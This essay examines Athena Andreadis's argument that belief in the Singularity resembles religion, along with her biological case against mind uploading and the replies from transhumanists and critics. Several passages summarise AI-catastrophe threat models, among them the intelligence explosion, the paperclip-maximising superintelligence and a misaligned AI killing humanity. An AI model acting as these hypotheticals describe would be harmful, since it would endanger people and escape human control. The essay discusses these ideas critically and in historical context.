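# Athena Andreadis on the Singularity as a quasi-religious belief

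## Who Athena Andreadis is and which claims she was answering

Athena Andreadis is a Greek-born molecular biologist, science fiction writer and editor who has lived in the United States since she was a student. From about 2008 to 2013 she published essays criticising transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, with technology. Many transhumanists then expected the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Those who expect it and think people should work to bring it about, or to make it safe, call themselves Singularitarians. Andreadis thought their belief repeated old religious patterns in technical language, and she made this argument in their own magazines and blogs.

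### Laboratory, fiction and blog

Andreadis came to America at eighteen on a full scholarship to Harvard and went on to MIT, according to Scientific American's author page *Athena Andreadis*, written shortly before April 2013. Star Trek Book Club's fan-run page *Athena Andreadis* lists her as a professor at the University of Massachusetts and a former assistant professor of neurology at Harvard.

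Andreadis studied alternative splicing, which lets a single gene yield several proteins. A cell makes an RNA copy of the gene, cuts stretches out of it and joins the rest, and it can vary which stretches it joins. According to Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are*, a page from 2005, she studied this process to learn about the working brain, dementia and intellectual disability. This background gives her more authority on brains than on computers. She drew on it in *Miranda Wrongs* (2010), where she wrote that she used artificial chromosomes and gene-silencing RNAs in the lab and "can barely get them to behave in homogeneous cell lines". Proposals for engineering better people tend to treat both as routine tools.

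Her first book for general readers, *To Seek Out New Life: The Biology of Star Trek*, used the television series to teach biology and some psychology and sociology. It led to invitations to speak at NASA laboratories, the Mars Society and the US National Institutes of Health. She also writes stories and poems, and she edited two science fiction anthologies, *The Other Half of the Sky* (2013) and *To Shape the Dark* (2016), the second about women scientists at work. Since late 2015 she has run Candlemark & Gleam, the small press that published them. Her blog, Astrogator's Logs, dates from 2006. It is part of her site Starship Reckless, which is named after a ship in her fiction, as she explains in the blog's *Archive for the 'Science Fiction & Fantasy' Category*.

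### A critic inside the movement

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to transhumanism, made Andreadis a fellow. In May 2009 she was a guest blogger at Sentient Developments, the blog of George Dvorsky, who sat on the institute's board. Her posts there included *If I Can't Dance, I Don't Want to Be Part of Your Revolution!* (2009), which the institute also published. She published two more essays in H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication edited by R. U. Sirius, who commissioned the second.

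Andreadis shared many views with her hosts. In the May 2009 essay she called herself a proponent of genetic engineering, an advocate of space exploration and "no Luddite, bio or otherwise". She wrote that she would not mind having wings that could truly lift her, and would mind even less living without fear of cancer or diabetes. Later that year, in the comments under her blog post *Another Double Hit!*, she listed replacement parts that surgeons already fit, from pig heart valves to cochlear implants and titanium hips, and concluded that the future body would be a hybrid. Centauri Dreams' *Reflections on a Mythic Voyager* (2011) quotes her as calling it "essential" that people leave Earth at some point, while warning that they can never conquer what they find there.

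Andreadis had never been a believer, though. She opens the same May 2009 essay by admitting that she could not warm to transhumanism or to cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction closest to it, and that she at first put this down to middle age. Jamais Cascio, a senior fellow at the institute, also had doubts. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a long magazine report of 2010, quotes him speaking at a New York bar during the 2009 Singularity Summit, the movement's annual conference, where he complained of a "Singularity mythology" whose proponents "dislike the body". At least two people with standing in these circles were making much the same complaint in the same year, and the institute kept both. This bears on the comparison with religion, because closed sects do not usually give fellowships to their critics.

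### The essays

Much of her writing is about uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The most relevant pieces include the following.

- Early 2008: an essay on Starship Reckless about the first people to live aboard starships. Centauri Dreams' *Human Outcomes Among the Stars* (2008) quotes its argument that rebuilding a brain synapse by synapse would produce a copy of the person and transfer nobody.
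- May 2009: *If I Can't Dance, I Don't Want to Be Part of Your Revolution!*, on the hostility to the body that she found in both transhumanism and cyberpunk.
- 19 October 2009, the date in Integral Options' *H+ -Ghost in the Shell* (2009): *Ghost in the Shell: Why Our Brains Will Never Live in the Matrix*, her fullest case against uploading, in H+ Magazine. She later reprinted it on her blog as an answer to the novelist Charles Stross, who had voiced doubts about the Singularity but thought uploading "not obviously impossible".
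- April 2010: *Miranda Wrongs: Reading Too Much into the Genome*, also in H+, against the idea that changing single genes could make people cleverer or more virtuous. An academic version ran in the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* as a reply to Mark Walker's "Genetic Virtue" proposal.
- 2013: *Floating Brains and Invasive Minds*, a guest post for Scientific American on a brain-to-brain signalling experiment and on brain tissue grown from stem cells. She expected the tissue research to lead to "better maintained brains in carbon bodies".

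None of the five is mainly about machine intelligence or Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity. Andreadis's remarks on both come in comment threads. When the October 2009 essay reached the technology forum Slashdot, somebody joked that nobody should tell Kurzweil, which delighted her. Under the same post, she passed on with approval the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that terror of death was distorting Kurzweil's vision. When a reader then asked about building a separate, conscious machine intelligence, she replied that this was "far likelier than uploading". She reserved judgment on whether such a mind would be superior, because it was unclear what superior meant and its makers would need time to tune it.

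That answer leaves open the possibility that machines can think, as does her definition of uploading. In *Ghost in the Shell* she took the word to mean the "recreation of an individual brain by physical transfer", as distinct from a simulation that behaves like the person. In the comments she granted that a sufficiently complex simulation would be conscious and a full person with a claim not to be enslaved, but she denied that it would be the original, who would still die. If she is right, Singularitarians can still hope for new minds, but not for their own survival through such a simulation.

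### The case for the Singularity

Andreadis was answering an argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of a coming "intelligence explosion". Brains are physical, and nothing known about them shows that human ability is the upper limit, so people might one day build a machine that outdoes them at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, that machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would design better ones still, and the process could continue without human help. Computers also work much faster than people, so later rounds might take far less time than the first. Good's argument doesn't depend on a particular date or a theory of consciousness. It does require each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and this assumption is the most open to criticism.

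Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the Singularity its name. In 1993 he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He argued that people can make rough guesses about the future because those shaping it think more or less as they do, and that they would lose this basis for guessing once the main actors were far more intelligent than any forecaster.

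He took the term from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) identifies the function in this case as the rate of progress. An ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every eighteen months has a finite value on every date, and the "elbow" where its curve seems to turn upward depends on the chart's scale. A true singularity requires the doublings to speed up. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. No physical process could complete infinitely many doublings, and nobody in the debate needs one to. Claims of steady exponential growth in computing often accompany claims of a Singularity, but such growth does not amount to one, however long it lasts. The break has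 to come from Good's feedback, and the growth curves are used mainly to estimate when that feedback might start.

Kurzweil worked on those curves. He had built reading machines for the blind and a well-known synthesizer, and he began tracking trends in technology to time his inventions. In the mid-1980s he noticed that the price of computing was falling even faster than implied by Moore's law, Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling about every two years. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, this process has multiplied computing power 20 quadrillion times in eighty years. That is about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months. A trend that has continued through so many changes of hardware is serious evidence, and Kurzweil treats it as one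 case of a wider law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology makes the next arrive sooner.

He draws two dates from it. He has said repeatedly that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...". He predicts that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence, by a factor he has put at a billion and, in the 2024 book, at "many millions". In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86 percent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

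The philosopher John Searle objected to Kurzweil that computational power and consciousness are different orders of thing, so more computing power does not by itself make a mind. Kurzweil replies that consciousness probably comes from the way a brain arranges information, and that the material carrying the information makes no difference. A photograph file, for example, looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a flash drive. If he is right, a good enough emulation of a brain would have whatever the brain had, including consciousness, and people could back themselves up. Andreadis attacked the premise that the material makes no difference harder than any other. Good's argument does not depend on that premise, because a machine could become far more intelligent than any human being even if every attempt at uploading failed.

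### Abundance and danger

Kurzweil welcomes all this. He expects very cheap energy, tiny robots that repair genes, and what he calls longevity escape velocity, the stage at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. He says that death takes away the things that give life meaning, and that people can escape it by merging with AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, worried about the same explosion. He helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and at conferences he used to ask Kurzweil from the audience whether the Singularity was good or bad and what anyone could do about it. Maisonneuve reports that Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was merely predicting more of the last century's progress, with superintelligent servants as the reward, when a real intelligence explosion could kill everyone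 by accident. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could kill people without malice because it could use their atoms. Yudkowsky wanted to work out in advance how to build "Friendly AI", a system with values that it would not later want to discard. The two camps never fully separated. Kurzweil joined the institute as an adviser and later became a board member, which linked him to the activists and gave them access to his connections.

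Andreadis wrote almost entirely against the first camp and said very little about the second. In her May 2009 essay, she described the Singularity's prophets as people who "can hardly wait to exchange their bodies" for versions that never forget anything or fail in bed. In about August 2012, a reader of Astrogator's Logs pointed her to an article in which the AI researcher Hugo de Garis described his falling-out with the transhumanists. She called the matter largely irrelevant, "like arguing the fine points of the Ptolemaic model". She added that any artificial intelligence that did arise would be completely different from human beings and would have no "niceness" built in, because nobody can quantify niceness. Yudkowsky started from a very similar worry, but he would have disputed that niceness can't be quantified, since his whole programme depended on finding a way to do it.

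## Her charge that belief in the Singularity works like a religion

Andreadis compared belief in the Singularity to religion only in passing, in a few sentences across two essays and one comment thread, usually while making a point about biology. She drew four different parallels, some more damaging to the Singularitarians than others.

### The parallels she drew

Andreadis gave the most attention to contempt for the body. *If I Can't Dance*, the copy of the May 2009 essay on her blog Astrogator's Logs, starts from "meat cage", a term many transhumanists used for the human body. She calls the attitude behind it "hoary dualism disguised as futuristic thinking". Dualism is the view that mind and body are separate and that one could exist without the other. Ascetics of other eras fasted, whipped themselves and gave up washing and sex. Those she calls "techno-monks" go further and want to discard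 the body.

The word dualism is slightly off. A strict dualist thinks a mind needs no matter, while Kurzweil thinks it is a pattern that always needs some hardware, though any good hardware will do. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) describes the movement's core idea in much the same way, as the claim that the mind reduces to information, which also characterises everything else in the universe. Still, a pattern that can leave one body and carry the person into another serves the purpose the soul once did, and that is probably all Andreadis needed. The comparison with monks fits less well. According to *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite* (2011), a press column on one of Kurzweil's San Francisco appearances, he obsessed over his diet and took 150 pills a day to stave off ageing. This is a strict discipline, but its purpose is to keep the body going.

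Her second parallel is prophecy. She calls people who "prophesy the coming of the Singularity" "neo-Rupturists", but doesn't explain the word. It seems to combine a rupture in history with the Rapture, when many evangelical Protestants believe Christ will lift the faithful out of the world. The joke was common. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, part of the engineering magazine's special report on the Singularity, uses the phrase "the rapture of the geeks" and links the idea to the age-old wish to escape death.

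Third, she calls it a transhumanist "article of faith" that intelligence "can and must be augmented". Experiments could test whether people can augment intelligence, though she doubted that it was a single thing that could be increased. The belief that people must augment it is a value judgment that no experiment could settle, so if either belief is a creed, it is this one.

The fourth parallel comes from *Miranda Wrongs*, her attack on schemes to improve people genetically, also on Astrogator's Logs. She writes that plans to raise virtue or intelligence follow the "linear progress model advanced by monotheistic religions", in which people are fallen and must strive for an ideal. That ideal is a god for the orthodox, and for transhumanists "it's often a post-singularity AI". She argues that evolution has no perfect end point. A trait perfected for one environment is worse in others, and a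 species that stops changing will almost certainly die out, however fine its final state. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to perfect people. It does little against Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires machines to be better than people at intellectual work but not perfect.

She adds that attempts to put a utopia into practice end "without exception" in slaughterhouses and concentration camps. That is too strong, since the Oneida Community, a Christian utopia in nineteenth-century New York State, became a cutlery company.

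Right after this passage she writes "higher level arguments aside" and returns to genes, which she calls the "foundation stone" of the discussion. She did not think the religious parallel was enough to make her case.

### Vita-More's reply and the Heaven's Gate quarrel

Natasha Vita-More, a designer and artist who had helped build the transhumanist movement in California since the 1980s, took the May essay personally. *Interpretive Dance of the Transhumanist Future* (Vita-More, 2009), published by the IEET on 10 June, opens with a glass of wine on a summer evening, after gardening, exercise, playing with the dog and flirting with her husband. Transhumanists, she says, have always valued health highly, because anyone who wants to live for centuries has to look after the body in the meantime. One of their mottos around 1997 was "Flex the mind, flex the body". The press used to mock them for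 being too physical, and she quotes *Wired* calling her a "bodybuilding guru".

Vita-More's reply answers the charge of joylessness, at least for her own circle. But she admits that health and fitness "seem to be missing" from the most recent transhumanist publications, and that the public knows the movement better for the Singularity and uploading. Andreadis had described what a newcomer in 2009 would have found by reading. The reply also leaves the dualism in place. Vita-More thinks people need not be "sequestered to one body", whether of carbon or anything else, and someone can exercise every morning and still regard the body as a replaceable vehicle.

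She answers that transhumanists support augmenting intelligence "as a fact, not an article of faith", and that books on emotional intelligence had been on their reading lists for over a decade. The reading lists show that transhumanists knew of more than one kind of intelligence. The word "fact" is a weaker answer, since it could apply at most to the "can".

Andreadis replied briefly in the comments. She corrected a misreading, saying she had never claimed that only carbon-based minds could feel empathy. She then restated her charge in a milder form, writing that transhumanism has many flavours but "the rupturist/millennarian strain is strong in it", and that any members who celebrate the body are a welcome corrective. Millenarianism is the belief that a sudden, total transformation of the world is near and will save or destroy those living. Her milder claim is much easier to defend than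 the sweeping one in her essay, which had called transhumanism as a whole "deeply anhedonic".

The quarrel began when Vita-More agreed that humans would struggle in non-biological bodies, and said that such bodies were meant for transhuman and posthuman beings, "not the human". Andreadis asked whether these beings would include the descendants of humans. If not, she wrote, "we'd be aiding in our own extinction", which would make transhumanism comparable to Heaven's Gate. Heaven's Gate was a Californian group whose leader and 38 followers killed themselves in March 1997. They saw their bodies as containers and expected to leave them for a spacecraft travelling behind a comet.

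Vita-More found the comparison bizarre. She said Heaven's Gate dealt in a "myth of salvation", whereas transhumanists deal in science. She also wondered whether Heaven's Gate members had been "dancing as much as they should have been".

The two women understood the comparison differently. Andreadis meant that people would be helping to bring about their own end for the sake of something that would not be them. Vita-More took her to mean that Vita-More's own beliefs were as baseless as the spacecraft. Vita-More had already answered Andreadis's actual point with "Of course the transhuman evolves from the human". Andreadis had made her comparison conditional with an "if", so it no longer applies once that answer is granted. Another commenter made the same point with *Homo habilis*, an early human species, which did not go extinct in any sad sense by having cleverer children. Andreadis had a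 better argument that she left out of the thread. She believed that uploading only makes a copy. If so, someone who uploads in the hope of waking up in the machine makes the same mistake as the people waiting for the comet, however good the science behind the machine.

Further down, a commenter called Stephen wrote that transhumanism is "a secularized Christian theology". Vita-More replied that nobody could verify such a statement and that transhumanism "has no basis in theology". Stephen pointed out that he hadn't said it was based on theology. They could both be right, since transhumanism could have descended from Christian theology without depending on it now. He ended by inviting her to give a seminar at his research institute in Australia, and she accepted.

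### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, had been working on the question of ancestry since 2006. He read Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec alongside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and called what he found Apocalyptic AI. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it in four parts. Believers see a divided world, with mind, machine and software on one side and body, biology and hardware on the other. They feel alienated in it because biological minds learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, which Moravec called the "Mind Fire", to overcome this. They also expect to live there after uploading their minds.

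Geraci sees a similarity even in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world is destroyed and the New Jerusalem replaces it. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, technology first creates a paradise on Earth and then eliminates biological life.

Andreadis also describes a division between mind and body, and her fallen humans resemble Geraci's alienated ones. Geraci's version fits Kurzweil better than her monks do, because one of his sources, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, promises believers a new body that cannot decay, and Kurzweil wants a new body. Geraci also has a different attitude to the word "religious", which Andreadis uses as a reproach. Geraci and Robinson say that engineers who promise immortal minds "have engaged in religious work", and treat these engineers as competitors of the churches.

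Geraci claims more than a resemblance, however. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he says these beliefs are "the result of" Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. Parallels in the texts cannot establish this, since people who fear death might invent similar hopes anywhere. A comparison between cultures would be better evidence, and he notes that other approaches to AI and robots are common in Japan. If the technology alone produced the belief, it should be about as common there as in the West. But Japan differs from the West in much besides religion, so this is suggestive at best. Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with modern religious bestsellers by Lindsey, Warren and Bell, and leaves open what explains the similarities.

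More recent critics have extended the parallel to people who expect AI to cause a disaster. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in most millenarian stories: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about superintelligence contain all six, with technologists as the rescuers. Thelot concludes from this likeness that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and that they are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they express. Neither Andreadis nor Geraci drew a practical conclusion of that kind.

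### What Singularitarians answered

In an email for *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*, Kurzweil wrote that any comparison of the Singularity with religion was "incorrect". He argued that religions arose in pre-scientific times and rest on faith, while his thesis came from "a detailed scientific analysis of the history of technology". He said people now need to update their understanding of the destiny of "our human-machine civilization" in the light of science. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* who had discussed the subject with him at length, disagreed. He told the columnist, "The remarkable thing about Ray is that he has no doubt," and answered "Exactly" when asked whether this was faith in the traditional sense.

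Kurzweil was describing where his thesis came from, while Kelly was describing how Kurzweil held it. A person can be more certain of a well-supported thesis than its support justifies. Kurzweil had also been less careful about the word "religion" before. Cannon (2014), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, quotes the line "we need a new religion" from Kurzweil's book. Cannon, a transhumanist, means this as praise. He thinks religion is evolving and that Kurzweil became famous by using its language.

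Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous campaigner annoyed by the novelist William Gibson's talk of a "geek rapture", wrote a longer reply, *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011). The campaigner argues that the Singularity is the opposite of religion because Singularitarians trust human skill rather than supernatural powers that work miracles. God brings about the Rapture, whereas the Singularity would leave gods with nothing to do, so Singularity Utopia recommends atheism to anyone who wants a philosophical label for it. In the campaigner's view, critics equate the technological future with paradise because both would be wonderful, which is like calling a car a cheetah because both are fast. Singularity Utopia also gives heart transplants as an example of technology that saves lives without being miraculous.

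The cheetah example is a fair answer to anyone who argues from one shared feature. Andreadis pointed to several, and most concern the believers' attitudes, which can be religious even without a god. The reply also makes the mistake it criticizes. It attributes Gibson's doubts to science fiction authors feeling threatened by a reality better than their stories, which is a guess about his motives and doesn't address his doubts. Michael Anissimov, another Singularitarian, argued similarly. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that theists who call the movement religious are really complaining about an intruder on their "traditional turf". That may be true of some theists, but Andreadis was defending biology.

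### Whether motives bear on truth

The best reply came from Yudkowsky, who was answering a slightly different accusation. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan, who had described the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, asked him why that description was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky said. "This never works."

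He then said the fact in question was how much each improvement an AI makes to itself would help it find the next. Suppose each gain is *k* times as large as the one before. If *k* is one half, the gains shrink each time and total only twice the first. If *k* stays at 1.1, the gain fifty rounds later is over a hundred times as large as the first. The real value of *k*, and how long it would stay above one, depend on algorithms and on what improvements are left to find. Some people would be escapists whatever the value was, so finding escapists among the believers is very weak evidence about it.

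This is right but incomplete, because people often treat believers' confidence as evidence, and believers' motives affect how strong that evidence is. In an invented example, a forecast has a 10% chance of being true, and enthusiasts would endorse it 90% of the time whether or not it is true. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, 100 are true and 900 are false, and the enthusiasts endorse 90 of the true ones and 810 of the false ones. Of the 900 they endorse, 90 are true, which is still 10%, so their endorsement doesn't change the chance that a forecast is true. If they endorsed only 30% of the false forecasts, they would endorse 90 true ones and 270 false ones, and their endorsement would raise the chance to 25%. An independent measurement whose result is nine times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false would raise the chance from 10% to 50%, whatever the person taking it hoped to find.

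So the charge of religiosity, if correct, defeats an argument from authority. Horgan used it this way in 2010, in *Scientific American*'s *Singularity Schtick*, after a *New York Times* article implied that the Singularity deserved respect because accomplished people believed in it. He wrote that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. But the charge can't lower the forecast below 10% unless enthusiasts endorse false forecasts more readily than true ones, and none of these critics gives a reason to think they do. The opinions of sceptics who would have rejected the idea on any evidence should be discounted in the same way.

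The resemblance to religion might also bear on how likely the Singularity is. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, and every date that has passed was wrong. If the Singularity belongs on that list, its starting probability should be very low. Most of the listed predictions, however, rest on scripture or revelation. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, founded in Bedford in 1919, whose members believed their leader was the daughter of God and campaigned for bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies. Kurzweil instead relies on what computing cost in a given year, which anyone can check. Those prices don't show that anybody will live forever, but they do give the part of his forecast about machines a kind of evidence that the Panacea Society lacked.

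The motives matter more for the parts of the forecast that the data don't settle. In *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, Kurzweil says that thoughts of mortality bring "profoundly sad and lonely feelings", and that he then goes back to "thinking about how I'm not going to die". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More recalls giving up psychic phenomena and traditional religion in his teens and turning to science "with those paths to any form of transcendence closed". These remarks give a reason to look hard at the promised immortality, and at dates that fall within a careful man's lifetime, though they have no bearing on whether machines can outthink people. Yudkowsky also distrusted the dates. He told Horgan that no graph could show when self-improving AI would arrive, or whether it was near or far.

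### Whether the charge fits those who expect catastrophe

Yudkowsky's fears have also been compared to religion. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* puts Kurzweil among the optimists and names Yudkowsky first among those who "feared the day of judgment". Yudkowsky certainly expects a sudden and total change, and millenarianism covers destruction as well as rescue. Andreadis's other parallels mostly don't fit his views. Fearing that an AI will kill everyone does not show contempt for the body, and Yudkowsky told Horgan that he didn't want to be a cyborg. The machine may have a god's powers in his account, but nobody is meant to imitate it or trust it.

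The pessimists' forecast also has no chosen people like the faithful who are saved in Revelation, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill those who had predicted it along with everyone else. Thelot gets all six stages partly by combining two groups, taking the escape from mortal bodies from the optimists and the threat to humanity from the pessimists. Combining them isn't entirely artificial, because Yudkowsky also considered both a disaster and a happy ending possible. He said that outcomes "can be made good" with hard work, but that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times by default.

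Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for a belief that one's family will die. Other motives, such as the pleasure of being among the few who know, would explain it better. Michael Lindvall, a Presbyterian pastor quoted in *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*, compared Kurzweil's followers to the Gnostics, early believers who in his words thought that "people save themselves by being smart". The comparison could apply at least as well to a small group of researchers who think the world's survival depends on their solving a technical problem. If such researchers would sound the alarm whether or not the danger was real, their alarm is weak evidence of danger.

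It would still not follow that the danger is small. Thelot's advice to policymakers depends on that conclusion, and the likeness to Revelation cannot establish it. A government facing a 10% risk of catastrophe would still face a 10% risk after learning that the people who warned it were frightened for ancient reasons. Andreadis never treated talk of extinction as a religious symptom, and she was the one who raised the subject in the thread with Vita-More.

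## Why she thinks minds and general intelligence are harder than engineers say

Andreadis thinks engineers underrate the difficulty of minds because they picture the brain as a computer and the mind as its program. In *Ghost in the Shell*, on Astrogator's Logs, she calls this the "analogy du siècle" and argues that it fails on the point that matters to someone who hopes to transfer a mind.

### A brain is never empty

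A brain forms as the embryo develops and can't be installed in a body later. A baby is born with one that is "already wired and functioning as a mind", whereas a computer leaves the factory blank and its owner adds software. Learning then changes the brain's wiring itself. People grow very few new neurons after birth, but the branches of existing neurons keep changing, as do the synapses where they meet. Andreadis writes that these structures "make and unmake us as individuals", which is why a stroke or dementia can change someone's character.

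This rules out a crude kind of uploading, in which someone pours a mind into an empty brain or an ordinary computer. A more careful uploader would scan the wiring and rebuild that as well, so the rebuilt brain would never be empty. To answer this plan, Andreadis needs her next claim, that a mind is "an emergent property" of "its specific brain". An emergent property belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts, as wetness belongs to water but not to a single molecule. Kurzweil could accept that minds emerge from brains, but he would dispute that a mind depends on one specific brain. He would say that a second brain with the same organisation would have the same mind, just as a second glass of water is as wet as the first.

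### Why an upload would be a copy

Suppose a scanner records a woman's brain without harming it, and a computer runs the copy. There are now two minds with the same memories up to the scan, and they start to differ at once. The woman will still die, and "be aware of the death process", whatever the mind in the computer believes about itself. If the scanner destroys her brain as it works, she only dies sooner. Andreadis concludes that uploading is an excellent way to leave "a clone-like descendant" but not a way to become immortal.

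The argument is about personal identity, or what makes someone today the same person as someone tomorrow, not about whether machines can think. No experiment on the copy could settle whether it is the same person as the original, because it would remember being the original and sincerely say so either way.

Philosophers disagree about whether being replaced by a copy is as good as surviving. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival, and that having one's memories and character continue in a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Andreadis doesn't consider this view, and her career in molecular biology gives her no special authority on the question. But the intuition on her side is strong, since few people would agree to die because a good copy of them existed.

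Her own standard, continuity of consciousness, is a bigger problem for her argument. Deep anaesthesia interrupts consciousness, and patients still wake up as themselves, so what has to continue is presumably the brain. Yet she accepts that a person could survive having their brain cells replaced, provided surgeons did it slowly. Moravec had imagined a surgeon replacing a brain bit by bit with electronics while the patient stayed awake. If people remain themselves when a new living cell replaces a neuron, it is hard to see why they wouldn't when the replacement is an electronic part that does the same job. Andreadis could answer that nobody will ever make such a part, but that engineering objection would not support her claim that moving a mind to a new container is "intrinsically impossible".

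She preferred repair, in which doctors would put young nerve cells, grown from embryonic stem cells, in the right spot, where the cells would have to survive, mature and form connections. She expected researchers to solve the technical problems eventually, but thought they would have to work so slowly to preserve the existing connections that the repair might never catch up with the decay. Researchers had sensibly begun with Parkinson's disease, because the damage there is concentrated in one small group of cells. In *Phase I Trial of hES Cell-Derived Dopaminergic Neurons for Parkinson's Disease*, Tabar and colleagues (2025) gave such cells to twelve patients, and brain scans eighteen months later indicated that the grafts had survived.

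### Leaky bags, short-lived neurons and genes

Andreadis opens *Ghost in the Shell* with an article she had read about memory chips. The main researcher in the article said that brain cells are "nothing but leaky bags of salt solution", and that fixing memory was "essentially a signal-processing problem" that needed no grand theory of the mind. According to a picture caption in the H+ version, which Integral Options copied in part, a lab behind this work is at the University of Southern California, where the attempt to replace damaged brain functions with electronics began with a small dish of living rat brains.

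Andreadis calls both remarks "not even wrong", which is too harsh on the second. Cochlear implants, which she had listed approvingly among replacement body parts, work by sending signals to the auditory nerve, and building them requires no theory of the mind. Memory is a harder case. She argues that doctors would need to know exactly what to repair, and where, to fix the hippocampus or cortex of someone with Alzheimer's disease.

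She also knew how hard neurons are to grow in a laboratory. Cells taken from a brain lived about three weeks in a dish, although they were "fed better than most children in developing countries", and those cultured as precursors never fully matured. Once electrical and chemical activity stops in a brain, its neurons deteriorate within seconds, so someone hoping to preserve a personality has very little time. The three-week limit turned out to be due to technique, as Lancaster and colleagues (2013), in *Cerebral Organoids Model Human Brain Development and Microcephaly*, grew small pieces of human brain tissue from stem cells and kept them alive for up to ten months.

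*Miranda Wrongs*, also on Astrogator's Logs, extends the complaint to genes. People have 20,000 to 25,000 of them, less than twice as many as a worm or a fly, so the number of genes can't explain the difference in minds. Genes carry instructions for proteins and RNAs, and a nervous system develops from their interactions with one another and with the environment. When researchers disable an important gene in an animal, related genes often take over, and the animal shows little visible change. She compares genes to the parts of a car, which can stop if it loses one screw or belt, although no single screw makes it run.

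Her best evidence is that the six regions of the genome that then seemed to matter most for IQ accounted for only about 1% of the differences in people's scores. *Gene Discovery and Polygenic Prediction* (Lee, Wedow and colleagues, 2018) raised the figure to between 7% and 10% of differences in cognitive performance, using a score built from variants across the whole genome. The increase supports her biology, since it came from adding up a great many tiny effects and not from finding a gene for intelligence. It gives less support to her practical conclusion, because she argued only against changing single genes, and parents choosing among embryos could use the total score without knowing what any one gene does.

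Models that treat neurons as leaky bags have also done better than she allowed. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain*, mapped the roughly 139,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and some 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing*, then simulated the fly's brain with a standard simplification that makes each neuron very nearly a leaky bag. The neuron collects charge, leaks some of it, and fires when enough has built up. The simulation still predicted which neurons make a fly start feeding when it tastes sugar.

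This is a long way from uploading even the fly. The map came from a dead brain cut into thin slices, whereas Andreadis was asking for a scan that left its owner alive. The model also left out learning and hormones, and nobody has shown that a particular fly's memories would survive the process. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

### Body, emotion and many kinds of intelligence

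Even a perfect scan would leave the new mind without a body, and much of the brain exists to interpret signals from one. Andreadis writes that without corrective "pingbacks" from the world, a brain can misjudge "to the point of hallucination". Her example is phantom limb pain, which people feel in an arm or leg they have lost. This is fair evidence that a human brain copes badly when familiar signals stop, but an uploader could supply simulated ones. She answers that recreating the entire universe in virtual reality is "god territory". But the uploader would need to imitate only the signals that reach the nerves, which is a much smaller task, though still an enormous one.

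In the H+ version, she also argued that a mind working at light speed would probably go mad because everything would seem to happen at once. She dropped this argument from the reprint. It was weak, since the operators could run the simulation as slowly as they liked.

In *If I Can't Dance*, on Astrogator's Logs, she adds that emotions "enable us to make decisions", so a mind without them would be worse at thinking as well as unhappier. In the comments she cites people whose emotions changed after accidents or strokes. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had described the best-known cases in *Descartes' Error* (1994). His patients had damage near the front of the brain and did well on intelligence tests, but made ruinous choices. These cases support her claim about decisions, but they also show that test performance can survive the loss of emotion. For her stronger claim, that people who lost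 their bodies might lose empathy and become "at best idiot savants, at worst psychotic killers", she offers only a short story by Paolo Bacigalupi.

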